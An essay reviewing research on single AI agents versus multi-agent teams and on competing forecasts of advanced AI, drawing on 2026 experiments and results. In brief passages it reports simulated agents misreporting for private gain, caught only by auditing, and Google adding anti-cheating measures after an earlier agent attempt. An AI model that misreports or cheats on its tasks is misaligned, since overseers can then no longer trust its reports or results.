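The term I(Y;M|C) is what M adds for someone who already knows C. It is zero, because the agent that wrote M had only C to go on, apart from random choices that have nothing to do with the answer. The term I(Y;C|M) is what C adds for someone who has read only M, and it cannot be negative. It follows that

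I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Tran and Kiela also state it in terms of error rates. An agent that has C could write M itself and then answer as the team would, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

The argument assumes that one agent already holds all of C and makes perfect use of it, which is a demanding condition. The number 8,051 contains all the information needed to find its two prime factors, so the message "83 × 97" adds nothing in the sense of the inequality, even though it would help anyone trying to factor the number. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a similar theorem for teams whose members all have the same evidence, and points out that the theorem does not rank real systems. A real model improves when it does more computation on the same evidence. A discussion between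 agents is one way to use that computation, but only experiments can show whether it is a good way.

### One agent and a team with the same budget

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required chaining several facts. In the "sequential" team, a planner divided the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn and another agent combined the results. In the "debate" team, two agents answered separately and criticised each other before a final agent gave the answer. The averages below cover both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

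| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent had the best average. It also used far fewer tokens than the teams, since no system had to use its full budget. The exception at 100 tokens is probably not evidence that teams work better, because Tran and Kiela say that no system could do any useful reasoning with so few. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the single agent scored 36.8% and the sequential team 65.4%. The team may have scored higher because it did more thinking, since Google's interface controls the budget only approximately and a team calls the model several times.

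The single agent's lead over the debate team had almost disappeared by 10,000 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate was ahead (47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens). With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed but more often led the team away from the question.

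Many earlier studies reported large gains from teams because they compared a team's answer with one quick answer from one model. A fairer baseline is the single model's most common answer over several attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one quick answer and the study also reported this baseline. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against the baseline. In eight of the nine studies, teams did worse than the baseline on average.

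In one of these studies (Choi and colleagues, 2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and test, and a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote on the answers the five agents gave before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time. The gain therefore came from having five answers, and the discussion undid part of it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can do this. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, that share changes by

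(1 − p)a − pb

Accuracy falls whenever p is greater than a/(a + b), which is 0.75 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. With these values, a team that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, while a team that starts at 90% falls to 84%. This calculation ignores that real agents are surely more likely to switch when most of the others disagree with them. But it explains how the same discussion could help weak models and harm strong ones.

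### Long tasks

Models use long or messy texts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing random tokens in the text Qwen3 had to read. The single agent still outperformed the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the team was clearly better at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

A task with many steps creates a similar difficulty, because the agent has to work with a growing record of its own earlier steps. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) consider an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. In their illustration, the chance of a mistake is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% by the twenty-second and 19% by the hundredth. A new agent that takes over with a short summary starts again near 1%, but each handover has about a 2% chance of causing a failure because the summary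 may leave out something important. On these figures, one agent gets through 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while a relay in which each agent handles five succeeds 71% of the time. With 100 transactions, the relay succeeds about 16% of the time and the single agent almost never does.

Those numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also ran a real version. They measured how one model's accuracy fell as its ledger grew and the loss from each handover, and predicted from this that a relay would start to do better at about ten transactions. The relay did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, and did not test the predicted crossover point.

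They also describe two results from other researchers. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without an error by having fresh agents vote on each step. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that six automatically designed teams nearly always did worse than repeated answers from one model, often at more than ten times the cost. But on a task that required a lot of reading, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

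These large gains from organisation support the collective view less than they seem to, because starting afresh from a summary does not require a second agent. Anchan and Sen mention systems in which a single agent removes finished work from its own context and carries on. The advantage comes from managing a limited memory, and a later model with a better memory would need such management less.

### When different agents hold different clues

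Tran and Kiela's argument also assumes that one agent already has all the information. This assumption does not hold in the experiments in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026). Han uses "institution" to mean a set of rules about who may see and report what, which reports count as evidence, and how the result reaches whoever decides. One experiment has twelve possible answers and sixteen cards, each with a clue such as "the answer is neither K nor E". No single card is enough to identify the answer, and no worker sees all the cards. The workers copy their clues into a standard form, a checking step rejects copies that do not match the cards, and the rest go into a shared table. A final call to the model reads the table and answers.

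With this procedure, a group built from an 8-billion-parameter model beat an unorganised 70-billion-parameter system by 58 percentage points. Both systems drew on the same sixteen cards and made five calls to their models, but the larger model reasoned from partial views of the evidence. Han then varied how the cards were dealt out to the small models:

| Distribution of cards | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
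|---|---|---|
| Three workers with two cards each | 36% | 26% |
| Three workers with four cards each | 76% | 96% |
| Four workers with four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

The models were the same in every row. Accuracy depended on whether the table contained enough clues to single out one answer, which it never did in the first row and did 94% of the time in the second. A stronger reasoner cannot make up for missing clues. In an extreme example from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and have to say whether the sum is odd, and even a very strong reasoner who knows only two of the numbers has to guess.

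Discussion alone is often not enough for agents to combine what each of them knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives groups of agents the hidden-profile tests that human committees often fail, and compares them with a single agent that has all the facts. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups of language models fail in many of the same ways as human groups, and adding agents or rounds of discussion does not reliably help. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, agents debating from divided facts did worse than random guessing among the four options. Han's groups succeed because, like the navy's navigation team, they have a procedure that makes each member report what only that member can see.

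Han's result is consistent with Tran and Kiela's theorem. The theorem compares a team with a single agent that has everything the team has, which the large model in Han's experiment did not. Han's procedure works by creating such an agent, since in the final call the 8-billion-parameter model reads all the relevant clues in one table. Whether a task needs a team therefore depends largely on who holds the information at the start and whether anything prevents one agent from reading all of it. For example, a single agent can read public documents but may have no right to see the private records of five competing companies.

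Han's negative results support the same conclusion. Three stronger models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) worked on tasks where the raw material already contained what they needed, such as dated records in which later entries replace earlier ones. The rules helped DeepSeek considerably and Gemini somewhat. They did not help Claude, and Han infers that Claude could do the same sorting itself. Each condition had only ten trials. In another experiment, rewriting the same records in a shared format made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether or not an audit had first removed bad ones. On MuSiQue questions, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower with a format based on a graph of linked facts than with the same passages set out in order.

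Rules about honesty worked only when someone could check the reports. In a simulation where some agents misreported for private gain, auditing 10% of the reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was 13.5 points higher than unaudited agents achieved with better private information. Punishment had no effect, however severe, if the auditors could not recognise a false report. Han did not observe this misreporting in real models, which reported truthfully in all 2,400 decisions of a separate trial. Most of these tasks are artificial, and their clean results (0% in one condition, 100% in another) would be unusual in ordinary work.

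### A team of small models against a large one

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring size and organisation on the same scale. The study used two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In the team, a small model planned the work and delegated it to three others, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agents had the same tools and used them directly. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with explicit reasoning switched on for the planner and the single agents.

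| Test | 8B alone | 8B team | 32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical tasks with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (chains of facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

On these figures, organising the small model into a team raised its scores about as much as quadrupling its size. The team gained 13 points on GPQA and 15 on AIME, while the larger model gained 15 and 5. The comparison slightly favours the team, because the small model did worse on GPQA with tools than the 50.0 it scored without them, so part of the team's gain came from using tools more sensibly. The AIME scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that the team's ten-point lead over the large model amounts to six questions.

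The planner mattered far more than the workers. With an 8-billion-parameter planner that reasoned before delegating, the team scored 23.0 on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter workers and 23.6 with 32-billion-parameter workers. Żywot and colleagues also kept a compact shared record of the work, so that the planner did not have to reread the whole history at every turn. This reduced token use by about 43% compared with the small model working alone. The team's success therefore depended a good deal on having one competent planner and a compact record of the work.

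### Which tasks suit a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, up from 180 in the first. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with similar limits on computation for single agents and teams. The agents in a team either worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated as equals or combined the last two arrangements.

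Compared with single agents, teams did best on financial analysis, where those with a coordinator solved 63.1% of the tasks and single agents solved 34.9%. One agent could examine news about regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Teams did worst on planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where they solved between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on their structure, and single agents solved 56.8%.

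The task of crafting a wall from diorite, a kind of stone, shows what went wrong. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Each step also depended on the one before, so the agents could not save time by working in parallel.

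The other tasks fell in between. The best teams gained 9% on web research and 6% on office work, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent on software engineering. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, using a team changed performance by −0.3%. Teams of independent agents, whose outputs were joined without being compared, did worst overall.

Kim and colleagues found that stronger models did better under every arrangement. They also report that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. One would expect this from the simple model of discussion, since agents that are mostly right have more to lose from each other's mistakes. The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the precise figure suggests. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term for fading gains in their equation failed both of their stricter statistical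 tests. A more general link between how well a single agent does on a task and how well any system does passed both. Office work is also an exception to the threshold, since debating teams did slightly better there than single agents that already solved 63% of the tasks.

An equation that uses only the strength of the model and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it. Their full equation, which adds the single agent's score and detailed measures of how the agents work together, raises this only to 37.3%. Organisation matters more for choosing between teams on a given task. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a rule based on the model's ability alone. The equation covers models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a task that suited a team then may not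 suit one now.

Adding agents soon brought diminishing returns. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, a weaker Gemini model did best with seven, and a stronger one peaked with fewer when its agents debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) found that in web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total use kept rising as agents were added, however, and token use does not measure the quality of the result.

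### A model that argues with itself

Some of the benefits of a group may be available inside a single model. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a different team that includes Agüera y Arcas, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They collected reasoning on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other fields. Another model then looked for four behaviours typical of conversation:

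- asking a question and answering it
- shifting to a different perspective
- setting perspectives against each other
- reconciling them

DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, was much more likely to show most of these conversational behaviours than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without that training. After controlling for text length, the difference was 35 percentage points for questions and answers, 21 for shifts of perspective and 19 for reconciliation. Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

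Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversation caused the better answers by altering a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. They had identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies words of surprise such as "Oh!" in dialogue. Strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Other patterns associated with conversation helped much less. Strengthening one at random raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation.

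The team also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. As its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, its output began to include self-questioning and comparisons of alternatives, though neither was rewarded. In another experiment, the team first trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the Qwen model trained first on dialogues scored about 38% and the one trained first on monologues 28%. For a small Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. Qwen without either kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so the dialogues mainly helped that model learn faster.

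These experiments are convincing evidence that questioning and revising help a model to reason, but weaker evidence that the benefit is social. The researchers count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but it could equally be described as noticing a mistake. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results against the target almost six more times per puzzle, which would help with number puzzles even without a conversation. A better test would compare dialogues with monologues that contain the same amount of checking.

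Another objection is that one network writing a dialogue is still one system. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion in a simulated group or a single mind simulating a discussion, and they mention theories that human thought is itself an internalised conversation. But the objection is right for the dispute about where intelligence is located. All the voices come from the same parameters and read the same text, so none has information that the others lack, and they are likely to share the same blind spots. A developer who copies the model copies all of them. The finding fits the individual view, which allows a system to have learned its methods from other people's arguments.

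Defenders of the collective view can still find some support here, because a method of reasoning that people developed in groups seems to work for a machine on its own. But the machine cannot obtain information that was never in its context by changing voices. For that it would need to consult a person, a database or an agent with different information.

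## What does each view predict about the arrival of advanced AI?

Forecasters who think one system can hold the intelligence that matters look at how fast the strongest system is improving. Those who think intelligence lies in networks of people, tools and institutions look at how much people use AI, how well AI agents work together and how quickly organisations change. These measures can move at very different speeds. In 2026 one AI model made progress on hundreds of open problems in mathematics while most people's daily lives hardly changed, so both camps could find support for their views that year.

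### From brain estimates to task lengths

Forecasts based on the individual view used to start from estimates of the brain's computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a brain performs roughly 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra used this as a low estimate of the computing needed to train a comparable machine. Her high estimate, about 10^41 operations, was the total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to figures in between, which depended on how much training data a neural network of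 roughly the brain's size would need.

Her forecast was then the first year in which

budget × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms ≥ operations required

With her assumptions about budgets, chips and algorithms, the median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Facts about the brain still left a wide range of possible dates. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 10^17. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, roughly the rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2010, they will take 28 years to get from the low estimate to the high one. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 20 times the low figure, and GPT-4 did not transform the world economy. This did not refute Cotra, who had thought the low figure was unlikely to be enough. But forecasters cannot turn an amount of computing into a date until someone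 measures what the resulting system can do.

Direct measurement has since largely replaced the brain estimates. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in the last year or so. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) puts most models below three hours. Starting from three hours, doubling every seven months would bring the length to an eight-hour workday after 10 months and a 40-hour week after 26. Doubling every four months would bring it to a 40-hour week after 15. This method doesn't depend on a theory of the brain, but it does depend on the trend continuing and on other work resembling software tasks with a clear test of success.

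The individual view's forecasts would look weaker if benchmark scores stalled while training runs kept growing, or if high scores failed to carry over to messy, unsupervised work. There is some evidence of the second problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When their project had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

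### Growth like a city's

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict an intelligence explosion that comes from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They describe this as "intelligence growing like a city", and call the picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike ability "almost certainly wrong". They expect agents to copy themselves to work on parts of a task and then combine the results, and people to move in and out of teams of people and agents many times a day.

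They argue mainly from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, not from upgrades to individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate people for longer than a human lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and say the system was more intelligent than he was.

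The primate example doesn't fit this pattern well. Evans and his co-authors cite Robin Dunbar, whose research links larger groups to larger brains, so the hardware improved too. The later examples fit better. But developers can copy and enlarge a model, which nobody could do with a brain, so human history is a weaker guide to how AI will develop.

Evans and colleagues give no date or measure of growth. Research on cities suggests a test, though not one they propose. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found that quantities such as wages and patents grow roughly in proportion to a city's population^1.15, so doubling the population multiplies them by about 2.2. If networks of agents behave like cities, doubling the number of agents should more than double what they achieve. In the experiments on small teams, by contrast, adding agents soon brought diminishing returns. But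 those teams each worked on one short task, while a city's advantage comes from people doing many different jobs over a long time. A fairer test would have thousands of agents doing different jobs for months.

### General ability that nobody built

The patchwork AGI hypothesis is easier to test. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse the trends. None could have produced the report alone. A network that could do this for every kind of task people routinely perform would amount to AGI, even if no developer had set out to build it.

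The reason to expect such networks is mostly economic. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so companies buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops. How soon this leads to general ability depends on the cost of connecting agents to each other and to existing businesses. Tomašev and his co-authors expect delay if that cost stays high, and a rapid rise in the network's abilities if shared communication standards bring it close to zero. A better program for distributing tasks could also produce a sudden jump. There might be no clear moment of arrival, so they suggest watching for several signs:

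- groups of agents routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general
- the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete keep getting harder
- new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability at a rising rate
- some agents settle into a stable, closely connected core
- problem-solving ability jumps while the group accumulates resources

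Testing for the first sign requires giving single agents and groups equal tools and computing budgets, as in the experiments on small teams, because the coordinator in the example might write the whole report alone if it had a search engine and could run code. If single agents could match groups in every field under these conditions, the patchwork hypothesis would be much less interesting.

Falling prices could also weaken the economic argument. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A specialist may still be cheaper than a general model, as Tomašev and his co-authors expect, but at some point the saving will be too small to justify coordinating several agents.

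### Models as libraries and markets

A different collective forecast is based on the view that large models are not agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare them to libraries, print and markets. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a language model sums up what an enormous number of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. The comparison is compatible with the computational view. They accept that an artificial system could one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent, because human brains do, but they say that making current models larger will not produce one. They think large models are likely to transform society, but say that nobody yet knows whether the effects will be as great as those of print,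 markets or bureaucracy. People had to build further institutions, such as peer review and libel law, to temper the effects of those earlier technologies.

They make one testable claim, that large models do best in situations that are common in their training data and worst in rare or entirely new ones. *AI as social technology*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, repeats it. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this claim, as they do against Landgrebe and Smith's similar claim about machine learning. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that developers now also train models by trial and error, so these models do more than summarise what people wrote. That answer is reasonable, but it means forecasters cannot assume that today's limits will apply to next year's models.

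James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 article on cultural technologies and the 2026 article on the plural explosion, which seem to conflict. The earlier one calls it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. The later one predicts that most "socially intelligent minds" will be non-biological. The two positions are compatible if the agents that developers build around a model have abilities the model lacks. The forecasts still differ because an agent can start work on its own, whereas a cultural technology, like a library, needs someone to use it.

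Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that a system outside human institutions lacks part of general intelligence. Courts, for example, reason through many people over long periods. Judges learn from earlier decisions and make new ones that later judges must take into account. An AI system that people use only as a tool takes no part in this. Bakshi lists institutional participation among 23 requirements for general intelligence. These requirements belong to different sciences, such as economics and anthropology, and he argues that none can be reduced to another. He concludes that no single technical advance can meet them all.

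The conclusion doesn't follow, because printing changed law, trade and science at once, although nobody can reduce any of these to the physics of ink. Bakshi himself grants that it is unresolved whether an individual AGI would be insufficient or merely incomplete. He gives no date for AGI, but he does state what would prove him wrong. One of his predictions would fail if a single new model improved by similar amounts on tests of physical skill and of formal reasoning, without separate training for each.

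### Decades of adoption

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as normal technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and spreading those products through society. Even if invention became arbitrarily fast, they expect the economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity, for example, hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The large gains came when factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

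AI progresses even more slowly where mistakes cause serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero mastered a board game in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn from crashes.

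Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on whether intelligence belongs to single minds or to collectives. Someone could believe that one machine will soon outthink every doctor and still expect hospitals to take twenty years to reorganise around it. The argument belongs with the collective forecasts because it uses the same inputs, such as how many hours people spend using AI and how quickly firms and regulators adapt.

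Headline adoption figures can give a very different picture from hours of use. A study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study put the gain in labour productivity at a quarter of those shares, or 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of their working hours to raise productivity by 10%. This calculation works much less well for an agent that runs overnight than for a chatbot that someone operates, because the agent can add a lot of output with hardly any human hours of use.

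Rapid change in hospitals, courts or other places where mistakes have serious consequences would count against the slow-diffusion forecast. Narayanan (2026) added another condition that July in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework applies "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI starting to improve itself. This makes clear what could overturn the framework, but many people who hold the individual view are worried about just such an intelligence explosion. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously, although he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

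### Mathematics, games and code in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the average effort as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

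OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find ten solutions at roughly $2,000.

This is strong evidence for the individual view. One system worked for a few hours with almost no help and solved problems that specialists had failed to solve. A defender of the collective view would point to what came before and after those hours. Mathematicians had chosen and stated the problems, and the model had learned from their papers. In the earlier release, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model, which then rewrote each argument for the proof checker Lean. About 45% of the October papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Proofs in Lean usually build on a library of definitions and theorems that hundreds of volunteers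 wrote.

A "single prompt" can also contain a great deal of human work. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with several colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had also added measures against cheating after an earlier attempt. Prompts for mathematics may be different. When OpenAI released the prompt behind an earlier proof, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort. An instruction to keep trying contains very little mathematics, so the people who wrote that prompt probably did little of the solving.

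Sutherland also suspects that some famous problems have easy solutions that experts missed because the problems' reputation for difficulty discouraged them from spending time on them. If so, part of the models' success comes from how mathematicians divide their attention, and the neglected easy solutions will eventually run low. The next few years should help show which reading is right. If progress slows once models have worked through the problems people have already posed, human mathematicians were supplying something essential. If models start to pose fruitful new problems and solve those too, the case for the individual view will be much stronger.

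The second part of the record is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players have to work out the rules of small interactive games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, he reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

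Such fast progress on unfamiliar games is a problem for forecasts that relied on earlier failures. Bakshi pointed to the previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, where models that had done well on the original puzzles scored between single digits and about 24%. He took this as a sign that progress on one benchmark does not carry over to the next. Astra has now scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores dropped again when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, as Bakshi's account would suggest, but they recovered most of the way in eight months.

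The same results give some support to people who emphasize what surrounds a model. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard setup. Forecasters who track single-model scores therefore need to record which software the model ran in and who built that software.

The third part is large code rewrites. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes a larger case at GitHub. One engineer, with a team's support, led most of the work of rebuilding the software behind the company's coding agent, which came to more than 800,000 lines of new code. It took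 about three and a half months and $120,000 of AI use. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

These rewrites show that AI can carry out very long projects under light supervision. But a rewrite starts from a working program, which many people may have spent years designing and correcting, and that program settles most questions about what the new version should do. The rewrites therefore provide little evidence about how well AI can decide what to build in the first place.

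All three achievements also have a clear test of success. A computer can check a formal proof, a game shows whether the player has won, and engineers can compare a rewritten program with the original. Kapoor and colleagues expected rapid progress on tasks of this kind. The record of 2026 is strong evidence against the view that a single system could not solve hard, unfamiliar problems. It does not show how soon such a system could run a research programme or a company, where success takes years to judge.

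### Ability in the laboratory and effects outside it

By August 2026, several AI company leaders were saying that the singularity had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It also warns that even an intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life. A month later, Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, called AI "still a rounding error in everyday life" and said that the change could take a century.

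These statements are compatible because the individual view could be right about when a machine will first be able to do a job, even if most employers don't let it do the job until the later date that the slow-diffusion forecast gives. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, in a year of major technical advances. Slow diffusion predicts this, but the evidence is weak because the strongest models had been available for only a few months, and even a fast transition would take longer than that to show up in national figures.

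Software development is a better test because its workers adopted AI early. In a note on Substack, Narayanan says that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers. They release new versions moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same pattern elsewhere, because people can hand AI the tasks they can specify but must still do the vaguer work between them. He would not expect a sudden change even if AI automated every well-defined task in most office jobs. His argument is plausible for current systems, but it assumes that the vaguer work will stay hard for machines, which proponents of the individual view dispute.

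Slow adoption also doesn't delay every effect. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about jobs does not extend to misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability without first reorganising a company. AI developers can adopt their own models as soon as they have trained them. New firms may also move faster than old ones. A new insurer that starts with AI agents has no decades-old procedures to redesign, though it still needs licences and customers.

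### Current expert forecasts

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) reports an August survey in which Anthropic asked its staff and a sample of US adults about a narrower milestone. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses an older forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events.

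| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, assuming it happens this century |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same assumption |
| Anthropic staff who responded | August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
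| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | By April 2025 | AI matches people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science | 95% chance by 2040 |

The first milestone is much harder than it sounds because it covers every occupation. Suppose that by some year AI had a 99% chance of beating strong professionals in each of 100 occupations. If those chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of beating them in all 100. Real occupations have a lot in common, so the true figure would be higher, but a single occupation in which AI still fell short would delay the milestone. A discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize requires success in only one field, so someone could consistently expect one by 2030 and the broader milestone around 2050.

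Narayanan and Kapoor object to the Metaculus question for the opposite reason. They think passing exams is weak evidence about whether AI could replace a professional, because exams test what language models do best. They add that definitions based on all economically valuable work keep changing, because automation makes some tasks cheap and people move to other work.

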